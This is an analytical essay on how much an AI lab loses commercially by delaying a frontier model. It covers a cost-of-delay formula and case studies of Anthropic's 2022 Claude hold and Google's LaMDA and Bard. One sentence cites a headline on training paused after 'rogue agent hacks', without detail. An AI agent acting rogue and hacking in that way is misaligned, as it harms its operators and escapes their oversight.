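# How much an AI lab loses by delaying a frontier model

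## What a delay can cost and how the cost can be measured

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable in existence when its developer finishes it. A handful of companies, usually called labs, build such models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Labs release stronger models many times a year, and none of them stays ahead for long. Occasionally a lab delays releasing a finished model or training a new one, often because of doubts about safety. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022, Google kept its chatbot model LaMDA to itself, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI kept strong models off the market for a time.

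Lab executives often say they cannot afford to delay a model because rivals would take their customers. The commercial penalty of a delay is the profit the lab would have made without it, minus the profit the lab actually made. The lab's accounts show the actual profit, but nobody can observe the profit it would have made, which is why estimates of the penalty differ so much.

### How a lab earns money from a model

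An investor's blog, InterCapital, describes three sales channels for Claude. Individuals subscribe for $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. Developers use an API (application programming interface) to send text from their own software to the model and receive answers, and they pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Large companies can also sign enterprise contracts that reserve computing capacity at a fixed rate.

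Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use. According to the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, its revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, of which about $13.1 billion came from enterprise customers on usage fees (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The customer base is also new. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 11,900 enterprises were each paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

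A lab that falls behind can lose sales within weeks, because customers don't have to wait for contracts to expire. In principle, it can win them back just as fast.

### Holding a release and pausing training

In a release hold, a lab keeps a finished model from general sale, though its staff may keep using it, for instance to write code or help build the next model. In a training pause, the lab stops building a model or starts late. A release hold loses the lab sales from the day the model would have gone on the market. A training pause doesn't reduce sales at first, because the lab has nothing new to sell yet. The lab loses sales months later if every subsequent release slips, but it may lose none if it makes up the time.

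Anthropic delayed training twice in 2026. It paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents that came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

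Press coverage of that announcement conflated the two kinds of delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a training delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) referred to the release in its headline and to training in its text. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for any estimate of cost because holding back a finished model in November loses November's sales, while starting to train one in January instead of November loses nothing until some point in 2027.

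Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day wait before using a new model to develop its successor. The wait slows research but doesn't affect sales, so any cost would be similar to that of a training pause.

### Losses and offsets

The most obvious loss is deferred revenue, meaning the sales a lab misses only while it holds the model back. (In accounting, the term means payments received in advance.) Despite the name, the lab never recovers most of this money. A company that needed code written in March and paid a rival for it will not pay for the same work again in May.

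Lasting share loss, from customers who leave during the delay and do not return after the release, is potentially much larger. How many leave depends partly on lead time, which is how long a lab's best model stays ahead of its rivals' models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab with a three-month lead that delays its release by two months has one month left to sell a model that no rival has matched.

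Delay might also weaken fundraising, since investors pay for expected growth, but this matters more for some labs than for others. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before its share sale, and Ortutay puts the proceeds of the sale at $81 billion. A company with that much money does not need a good quarter to pay the next quarter's bills, though a young lab between funding rounds might.

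Two further losses are harder to price. If nobody outside the lab uses a model, the lab gets no complaints and no evidence of where it fails, and no outside developers build tools around it. Staff may also leave a lab that does not ship. But staff also leave labs that they think are going too fast. Nolan's November story mentions several prominent safety researchers who had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. He has an obvious interest in that being true, though anyone who hires for a living would probably find it plausible.

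That effect on recruiting is one of the offsets, the gains that a lab should subtract from its losses. Customers may also prefer a supplier with a reputation for care. A delay can also prevent a faulty launch, such as Google's rushed launch of its chatbot Bard. Outsiders most easily forget the offset from a capacity constraint, a shortage of computing power that keeps a lab from serving all the demand it has. If every machine is already busy with paying customers, a new model can only displace work the lab is already selling, so the delay costs little more than the difference in price between the new model's work and the work it would displace.

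### A formula for the penalty

The loss of sales, before offsets, comes to

P = mL(D + s · h / ln 2)

Here L is the monthly revenue that the model would have added. It excludes customers who would only have switched from the lab's older model, since they are already paying. *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D*, a short Cambridge note by Rick Mitchell (2017), makes the same deduction, calculating the cost of delay as the gross margin on lost sales minus what the existing product continues to earn. In the note's example, a product with mature sales of £10 million a year and a 50% margin loses about £100,000 for each week of delay.

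Sales that a new model takes from the lab's own older models have to be deducted from the cost of a delay, and this deduction can be large. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell, while usage of the rival models Fradkin compared showed no obvious change. Much of the new model's sales therefore replaced Anthropic's own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly the same month with no visible drop in usage of the models it might have displaced, so a delay would have cost Google nearly all of that model's sales.

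The gross margin m is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Herrera and Kahn put Anthropic's cost of serving tokens at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a margin of about 85%. The right figure for a delay may be higher, because a lab saves nothing by idling machines it must pay for anyway. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. The lab recovers some of the machines' value if its researchers can use them.

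D is the length of the delay in months, s is the fraction of L still missing on release day, and h is the number of months in which that missing part halves. After t months the missing fraction has shrunk to s · 2^(−t/h). Adding this up over all the months after release gives s · h / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.693. The whole bracket is therefore the total loss in months' worth of sales, with D months lost before release and the rest lost while customers returned. Playbook's *Cost of delay*, a vendor's guide, similarly divides the cost into lost months and a lower peak.

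As an example with invented figures, suppose the model would have earned $100 million a month after serving costs (mL = $100 million) and the lab delays it for two months. On release day, half of the expected revenue is missing, and the missing part halves every three months. The bracket is 2 + 0.5 × 3 / 0.693, or about 4.16, so the penalty is about $416 million. In the table below, only customers' behavior after release varies.

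| Invented case (mL = $100 million, D = 2 months) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| All customers are there on release day (s = 0) | $200 million |
| Half the revenue is missing; the gap halves every 3 months | about $416 million |
| Half the revenue is missing; the gap halves every 12 months | about $1.07 billion |
| Half the revenue never comes back, counted over 36 months after release | $2 billion |

The same two-month delay costs ten times as much in the last row as in the first. Doubling the delay to four months in the second row, with s and h unchanged, would add only $200 million. Permanently losing even one eighteenth of the revenue would cost as much over 36 months as the two-month hold itself. Whether customers come back therefore deserves far more attention than the length of the delay.

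Multihoming, the practice of using several labs' models at once, is one reason to think customers leave and return quickly. Fradkin found it in all four popular applications he examined, two for coding and two for chat. He also found that usage of a new model jumps and then settles within a few weeks. A customer who already has accounts with three labs can leave one in an afternoon and return as quickly, which would make s large and h short. However, his sample covers only three months, leans toward programmers and people chatting with fictional characters, and leaves out everyone who uses a lab's own app.

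However, Fradkin's data also suggest that some customers are slow to switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its high usage at $3 per million tokens while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored better on a coding benchmark, 72.9% against 60.4%. Habit, or tools that developers had tuned to Claude, may explain this. Reluctance to switch protects a lab during a delay because existing customers stay, but it also makes customers who did leave harder to win back if they have grown used to another model.

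The formula also holds L constant. Lab revenue has been growing very fast, which pushes the true figure up, but rivals catch up, which pushes it down. The formula treats s as independent of D, although a two-week delay presumably drives away fewer customers than a six-month one. The 36-month row also assumes that a customer lost over one model stays away for several later generations, which is a strong assumption when market positions change every few months.

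### The missing comparison

Estimating L, s and h for a real case requires knowing what the lab would have sold had it not waited. Comparing revenue before and after a release is not enough to establish this. Fradkin says his own before-and-after comparisons assume that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time and that the release did not itself draw people to the marketplace or away from it. Both assumptions can easily fail in AI, where other important events often coincide with a release.

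It is hard to tell from a lab's revenue how much a delay cost it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered poor by the company's standards. He names several possible causes: users disliked some of its models, customers had trouble with the data retention terms on another, OpenAI's competing Astra was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. Anthropic's strongest models had also been off the market between April and July, but estimating the effect of that absence would first require working out how much of the slowdown the other causes explain. Rapid growth can also hide a loss, since a lab whose revenue rises by 45% in three months could lose a billion dollars to a delay and still report a record quarter.

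### What share prices can and cannot show

Economists partly get around this with an event study, which estimates the value of a piece of news from the share price move around it. They estimate how much the company's shares would have moved with the market that day and subtract this from the actual move to get the abnormal return. Multiplying the abnormal return by the company's market value gives the change in the future profit investors expect, including the effect of lasting market share losses that would not yet appear in any quarterly report.

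*Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997) is the classic application to delays. Across 101 firms that announced they would miss a promised launch date, market value fell by 5.25% on average, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars. Industry competitiveness was among the factors that predicted the size of the change. A later study of 450 delayed firms, *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance*, used company accounts instead of share prices and found a median abnormal decline in return on assets of 2.70% to 3.44% over three years. In Georgia Tech's summary of the research, Singhal says software and hardware firms are especially exposed because of short product lives and intense competition, both of which also apply to AI labs.

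However, AMA's *Scholarly Insights* (2017), a digest of marketing research, points out that valuing a decision by the share price assumes investors can immediately and accurately judge its effect on future cash flows. The method also works only if the company is listed, the announcement surprises investors, and no other news moves the share price that day.

Anthropic's announcement of November 30 met the first two conditions. Its shares had begun trading on November 19, and Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus in October that the company would not slow down on its own. The shares closed up 15.86% on a day when the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Subtracting the index's gain gives an abnormal return of about 14 percentage points, whereas Hendricks and Singhal's average was negative. Taken at face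 value, this return implies that investors thought the delay was excellent news.

Hardly any of that rise can safely be attributed to the delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how they normally move, and they had already risen the Friday before. The Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) points to bargain hunters, since the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the previous week, and to a Reuters story that day that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cybersecurity shares jumped as well, Cloudflare by 11.9%. Anthropic's market value rose by $190 billion in one session, more than eleven times its revenue for the first half of the year, and it is hard to see how starting a training run six weeks late could be worth that much. At most, the rise shows that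 investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

The older studies are some guide to the sales an AI lab loses directly during a delay, but a poor guide to how investors and customers will judge the lab. A customer who needs a better model today can't buy it whatever the reason for the delay, so the lost sales should be similar. But when a firm misses a promised date because its product doesn't work, investors learn that sales will come late and that the product or its managers may be worse than they thought. Much of the 5.25% may be a reaction to those doubts about the product or managers. Matt Mitchell (2023), in *Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays*, lists causes of delay as different as overambitious technology, quality problems and a deliberate wish to protect sales of an existing product. A lab that holds back a working model over safety sends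 a different signal, possibly a flattering one if customers conclude that the model must be very capable.

Labs also choose when to wait. A company with a comfortable lead, or with no spare machines to run a new model on, loses little by waiting and so is more likely to do it. Recorded delays may therefore understate what a delay would cost a lab in a tight race. Delays imposed by someone else avoid part of this problem, because the lab did not choose the timing.

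## Anthropic's first Claude, held back in 2022

In 2022 Anthropic, then a year-old company of about 50 people, trained the first version of Claude and voluntarily kept it off the market, which became the industry's best-known release hold. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users. Anthropic had nothing else on general sale, so there was no drop in revenue from which to measure the loss. Any estimate depends on a guess about how Claude would have done in ChatGPT's place.

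### What Anthropic said in 2023 and what Amodei said later

The written explanation closest in time to the events is Anthropic's essay *Core views on AI safety*, dated March 8, 2023. In it, the company wrote that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. Anthropic also wrote that it rarely publishes work on making models more capable because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It warned that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems.

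Anthropic said it held Claude back because it worried about how a release would affect other companies. It did not claim that Claude had failed a test, so by its own account it was not responding to a red flag, an internal finding that a model may be unsafe to release. It ended the hold when other companies had nearly caught up. A lab that waits that long deliberately gives up almost all of its lead time.

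*Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, described the choice as Amodei's own. By this account, he knew that a release could bring fame and fortune but feared it could set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he chose more internal safety testing. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told the magazine, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut".

Amodei discussed the delay again in February 2026 on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, in remarks that NDTV quoted at length. He said Anthropic had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. Once another company had launched, Anthropic concluded that the race had begun and that it could release too. Amodei said that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay, but that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Tech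 Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same account.

The later versions agree with the 2023 essay on the main facts, but the emphasis moved from safety research to the arms race. By 2026 Amodei knew how large ChatGPT had become, which nobody knew in 2022. On the podcast the hold came up alongside Anthropic's lobbying on chip policy, which Amodei said had made some of the company's own suppliers very angry. Both are examples of Anthropic acting against its commercial interest, and the hold is a stronger example the more it cost. This doesn't suggest that Amodei's account is false, but it is a reason not to treat "very commercially expensive" as a measurement.

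### Counting the months

Anthropic dated the model's training to spring 2022, but Perrigo wrote that the company finished it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT appeared. Both could be right if the basic training ended in spring and the work of turning the model into a chatbot ended in summer.

Some people could use Claude before March. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic*, selected partners and researchers had access in late 2022, and a wider test version followed in early 2023. A news report quoted by WRAL TechWire dated the start of a limited test to January.

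| Counting from | Months until Claude's release in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Training, by Anthropic's date (spring 2022) | 10 to 12 |
| The finished chatbot, by Perrigo's date (about late August 2022) | 6 to 7 |
| ChatGPT's launch (November 30, 2022) | 3 to 4 |

The delay that counts toward the penalty starts on the day Anthropic would otherwise have begun selling Claude. Labs spend time preparing a model for release after training ends. OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was nearly ready in November 2022 after months of testing and tuning, and OpenAI still planned to release it only in early 2023. If Claude was fit for release in late August, the hold lasted six or seven months. If it needed another three months of preparation, Anthropic would have launched it at about the same time as ChatGPT, and the hold lasted only three or four months.

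Claude's head start would also have been short. Kevin Roose reported in a New York Times column (reprinted by the academic blogger Tony (2023) in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*) that OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot and needed only 13 days to release it once executives gave the order. If Anthropic had launched a successful Claude in September 2022, OpenAI could probably have responded by October.

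A head start of a few weeks might still have been very valuable, since ChatGPT has kept its lead among consumers. But Anthropic gave up a chance at being first with a competitor close behind, which is worth less than ChatGPT's actual position.

### Could Anthropic have served a mass audience?

Money was not Anthropic's tightest limit. The company raised $580 million in April 2022, including $500 million from the cryptocurrency firm FTX, according to Wikipedia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the computing cost of an average ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents". Roose counted about five million visits a day two months after ChatGPT's launch. Assuming one conversation per visit at five cents each, the computing cost was $250,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a week. Half a year at that level would have cost Anthropic about $45 million, or 8% of what it had raised.

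Computing power and staff would have been harder to find. Users in Japan crashed ChatGPT's site within hours of its launch, and OpenAI's internal dashboards "were just always red", a researcher recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI had about 375 employees and had been working with Microsoft, one of the world's largest owners of data centers, since 2019, but it kept running out of computing power. Anthropic, which Perrigo called the smallest, youngest and least well-financed of the frontier labs, would have run short much sooner. It also could not have trained the next Claude on machines that were answering free users' questions.

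Still, ChatGPT grew to 30 million users despite its error pages, and success on that scale attracts money for more machines. Within about two months of the launch, OpenAI had reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Anthropic would have had to find a similar partner quickly, but one was probably within reach, since Google invested almost $400 million in Anthropic in early 2023, when Claude was still in limited testing. The shortage of machines would have slowed an early Claude, but it is very unlikely to have stopped it.

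Demand was the bigger unknown. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. When it gave a prototype of ChatGPT to about 50 friends and relatives, only about a tenth used it every day. ChatGPT passed one million users in five days, although most guesses in a staff poll before the launch had ranged from 10,000 to 50,000, and colleagues had called a guess of one million wildly optimistic.

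OpenAI's staff did not foresee ChatGPT's success, so Claude's success was not assured. ChatGPT ran on an improved version of a two-year-old model, so its appeal must have depended a lot on being free and easy to use. Anthropic might have offered Claude in the same way, or it might have sold access only to a few companies and not reached the public.

### Did the decision cost billions?

Perrigo wrote that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars" but gave no calculation. TIME disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns the magazine, is an investor in Anthropic. Whether the figure is accurate depends on what kind of loss Perrigo meant.

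Holding Claude back deferred almost no revenue. ChatGPT was free until February 2023, when OpenAI began selling a $20 monthly subscription, and it ran up a large computing bill before then. A public Claude would probably have lost money for most of the hold. In the penalty formula, almost all of the loss comes from customers Anthropic was still missing after release.

"Billions" looks too high if it means sales already lost by mid-2024. The Verge put ChatGPT's revenue at $4 billion a year in late 2024. At that rate, ChatGPT would have earned about $5.3 billion between its first subscription in February 2023 and Perrigo's interview with Amodei in May 2024. The true figure must be well below that, because revenue was growing throughout. To have missed even $2 billion, Anthropic would have had to take more than a third of this inflated total. The commercial penalty is also lost profit rather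 than lost sales, and OpenAI was losing money.

The figure is much easier to defend as a loss in company value. Investors valued OpenAI at $150 billion by late 2024, and ChatGPT was by far its best-known product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 billion of that value came from leading the consumer market, and that a Claude launched in 2022 had a one in ten chance of winning a fifth of that $100 billion. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 billion, or $2 billion. One in ten seems reasonable for a strong chatbot with a few weeks' head start, so Perrigo's judgment is plausible on this reading. A skeptic could defensibly put the chance at one in fifty, which would cut the loss to $400 million.

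The gap between the two labs' fundraising in early 2023, $10 billion for OpenAI and almost $400 million for Anthropic, doesn't measure what Anthropic lost by delaying. Microsoft had backed OpenAI since 2019 and was also buying a stake in the company that was about to release GPT-4. Investors' money isn't profit either, because the lab gives up shares in exchange, so Anthropic lost only the chance to sell its shares at a higher price.

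These estimates all rely on what people learned after November 2022. Someone at Anthropic who shared the expectations of OpenAI's staff that summer would have estimated a much smaller loss, since 50,000 users would bring in $12 million a year even if every one of them paid $20 a month. On that estimate, holding Claude back cost little and didn't require much resistance to commercial pressure. Amodei may have expected much more, as Perrigo's account implies, but that account dates from after ChatGPT had shown how large the market was.

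### Did news of Claude hurry ChatGPT out?

In a less flattering version of the story, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out partly because it had heard about Claude. People were discussing this possibility within weeks of Anthropic's March 2023 essay. One participant in an online debate about the essay said their best guess was that somebody at OpenAI had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude, but gave this only about a 30% chance of being right.

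Roose's column is the strongest support from the time. He reported that in mid-November 2022 OpenAI's executives dropped their plan to wait for GPT-4 and told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Some executives worried that rival companies would upstage OpenAI with their own chatbots. Roose's sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the company, and he did not identify the rivals.

Anthropic fits the description well. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020, seven more employees soon followed, and selected outsiders were trying Claude in late 2022. News could easily have traveled between former colleagues at the two companies. But Google also had an unreleased chatbot, and Meta had just released two models, although both did badly.

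OpenAI staff have given other reasons for the launch under their own names. Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, who worked on the model, told The Verge that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, cast the deciding vote. Schulman and Altman both thought it was important to get AI to people quickly, while others wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described the launch as a research preview, partly meant to collect public feedback and fix flaws (Heaven, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, MIT Technology Review, 2023).

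Forbes gave a third explanation in February 2023, in a passage that Simon Willison (2025) later quoted. It reported that Altman and colleagues had shelved ChatGPT in fall 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They changed course in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off an AI boom.

These explanations are compatible. Roose gave both the fear of rivals and the wish for feedback, and executives who were tired of their specialized tools could also have been nervous about competitors. Named employees speaking for their company have little reason to admit that a smaller rival frightened them, and current and former staff who talk anonymously may have grudges. The low guesses in the staff poll count somewhat against a panic, since a company that expects 50,000 users is not acting as if a market were at stake.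 But the staff who answered the poll may not have included the executives who gave the order.

Competition very probably played some part in the timing, and there is perhaps an even chance that Claude in particular did.

### Did the hold slow the race?

If the suspicion is correct, the hold seems to have failed both to prevent the race and to keep Claude's commercial value for Anthropic. Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months could still be true, depending on what one compares the hold with.

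Holding Claude back probably delayed the AI race by up to three months. If Anthropic had released it in late August 2022, OpenAI could have responded in two weeks, and Google, which declared a "code red" after ChatGPT, would presumably have been alarmed sooner. But if an early Claude had flopped as BlenderBot did, it would not have started a race, and holding it back gained nothing.

Compared with never building Claude, or with keeping it perfectly secret, building it and holding it back may have sped up the race. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 with several chatbots in early 2023. If rumors of Claude led it to launch ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, Claude brought the race forward by one to four months even though Anthropic had not released it. Critics who say Anthropic hastened the race by building Claude and defenders who say it showed restraint by not releasing it can therefore both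 be right.

Amodei has compared the choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. Anthropic's conduct resembles a familiar strategy for repeated games, which is to cooperate until the other side defects and then defect too. That strategy can restrain an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. OpenAI had made no agreement to wait, and Anthropic's essay explaining its reasons came out more than three months after ChatGPT. Rumors of a strong rival chatbot, without any word that Anthropic meant to hold it back, would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

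Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. During the delay, its researchers had a strong model to use for safety research when few outsiders had one, though they could have studied the same model while customers were using it.

### What Anthropic's later growth proves

Anthropic recovered, with most of its growth coming from businesses. By late 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion, according to Fortune, and its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was on course to approach $10 billion by the end of the year. It never caught up with OpenAI in the consumer market. More than 900 million people were using OpenAI's products by early 2026, according to DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal*.

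This growth refutes the strongest version of the executives' argument, that a lab cannot survive letting a rival go first. Anthropic did so at a bad time, when it had few resources and the public was forming its idea of what an AI chatbot is. It survived because a second market opened later. Most of its large business customers began spending heavily only after September 2025, two and a half years after the hold ended, so the hold could hardly have driven them away.

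The growth doesn't show that the penalty was small, because an Anthropic that had launched in 2022 might have had the same business customers and a large consumer audience as well. Earlier subscription income could have paid for more computing power and faster progress on later models. But a huge free audience could also have taken up the computing power and staff that Anthropic used to win business customers, in which case part of the later revenue counts as a gain from the delay.

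Many people in the AI safety community took the hold as a sign that Anthropic would put safety ahead of money, according to Perrigo. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that praised the hold as a deliberate show of restraint. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped make ChatGPT good at conversation, left OpenAI, complaining that it had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Schulman, who had pushed for ChatGPT's early release, moved to Anthropic the same year. The hold was at most one of several reasons for either move. But researchers of that rank are scarce, and a young company competing for them with much richer ones would have paid a good deal for the same reputation.

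Amodei called the situation in 2022 a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a strong model that the public had not seen. The phrase also fits the commercial loss. Anthropic had no customers to lose that year, but it gave up a chance to be first in a market that did not yet exist. A lab that holds a model back now risks losing paying customers, but it is too late for any lab to be first with a consumer chatbot.

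## Google's unreleased LaMDA and the rushed launch of Bard

Google had a working chatbot about two years before ChatGPT but did not release it to the public. After ChatGPT's success, it released Bard in March 2023, though members of its own risk team thought the chatbot could cause harm. Google's losses are easier to trace than Anthropic's because it already had an enormous search advertising business to lose, and its parent company, Alphabet, publishes quarterly accounts and has a share price.

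### The chatbot Google kept to itself

The Wall Street Journal reported most of this history in March 2023, in an article that Fox Business also ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project. Google first made it public in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with an earlier language model. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google therefore had a specific concern about its model, while Anthropic has said that it had none about its own.

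Noam Shazeer then joined De Freitas. Shazeer had helped develop the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and similar models. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. Shazeer and De Freitas also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month for tasks such as checking the weather. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives stopped short of a public demonstration.

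In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, played two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at Google's annual conference. LaMDA answered questions as Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at the next year's conference. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside Google. Google later fired him over his public disclosures. In August 2022 Google let the public try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in a few structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022).

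Google held back its chatbot for between two and three years after the first refusal in 2020, but it faced a popular rival for less than four months of that time, from ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022 to Bard's opening in March 2023. The shorter period is better for estimating lost customers, because Google's users had no obvious alternative before ChatGPT.

How good LaMDA was is disputed. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, has said that it "was ChatGPT before ChatGPT" (ITPro, *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*). *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant Google had built on LaMDA, found it of little use. Other testers got recommendations for restaurants that didn't exist. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could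 safely use every day. But ChatGPT also invented things, and the public forgave it. If Google had released LaMDA early, it might have done as well as ChatGPT or flopped as Meta's BlenderBot did.

### Why Google waited

At a Google staff meeting in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's launch, one of the most popular questions from employees was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given that it had had LaMDA for a while (CNBC, carried by Newsio, 2022). Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, answered that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust its answers. Dean said the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup. He also said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout and that language models would produce false answers, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs.

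Google was already citing prudence as its reason for moving slowly before ChatGPT launched, when its executives did not yet have a rival's success to explain away. Four weeks before the launch, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press that it would not be responsible for Google to let people produce material in bulk without controls. Staff had also worried for years about repeating Microsoft's experience with Tay, a 2016 chatbot that users quickly goaded into supporting Hitler.

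Protecting Google's reputation was a good reason to keep LaMDA out of the search page, but a weaker reason not to release a separate app with a different name and a warning label. Google released such an app, Bard, in March 2023, and could have done so in 2021.

Google had another reason to wait. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives were wary of the risk to search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion of revenue in 2022. A chatbot gives one answer instead of a list of links with ads among them. Its answers also cost more to produce, and they could reduce traffic to websites and worsen Google's long feud with publishers.

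The penalty formula subtracts the sales that a new model takes from its maker's older products. For a startup with no older products, the deduction is zero. For Google in 2021, the lost search revenue might have exceeded the chatbot's own revenue, which would have made waiting profitable. After ChatGPT launched, people who preferred a chatbot to a search page could leave Google whether or not it offered one, so a Google chatbot would keep some users who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

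That change explains Google's conduct better than its principles do. The company adopted seven AI principles in 2018, including a promise to build and test AI for safety, and its leaders cited them when they declined to release Meena. The same principles still applied in 2023, when Google lowered its standard for release. LaMDA was unreliable, and executives probably did believe that it was. But for several years Google happened to lose very little by being cautious, and its caution did not last long once it stood to lose more.

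### The price of getting Shazeer back

Shazeer and De Freitas grew frustrated and prepared to leave. Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates. Shazeer later said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

In August 2024 Google rehired both men and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main AI model, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep selling the technology to others. Fortune (2025) reported that US antitrust officials later examined whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a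 merger review.

The Wall Street Journal found that Google made the deal mainly to get Shazeer back, according to a TipRanks summary. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* adds that Google cofounder Sergey Brin played a key role and had said publicly that the company had been too timid about releasing AI products.

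The full $2.7 billion overstates what Google lost by holding back LaMDA. Google also got a license and some other staff for that money, and it would have had to pay Shazeer a great deal to stay through the AI boom in any case. He might have left even if Google had released LaMDA.

AI talent was expensive in other deals too, whatever the reason a company lacked it. In 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion for staff and licensing rights from Windsurf, a coding startup, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). That deal did not result from Google withholding a model. Microsoft paid $650 million in March 2024 for a similar arrangement with Inflection, a rival of OpenAI, according to Quartz. Character.AI had raised about $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Entrepreneur, so Google paid 2.7 times the whole company's recent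 valuation.

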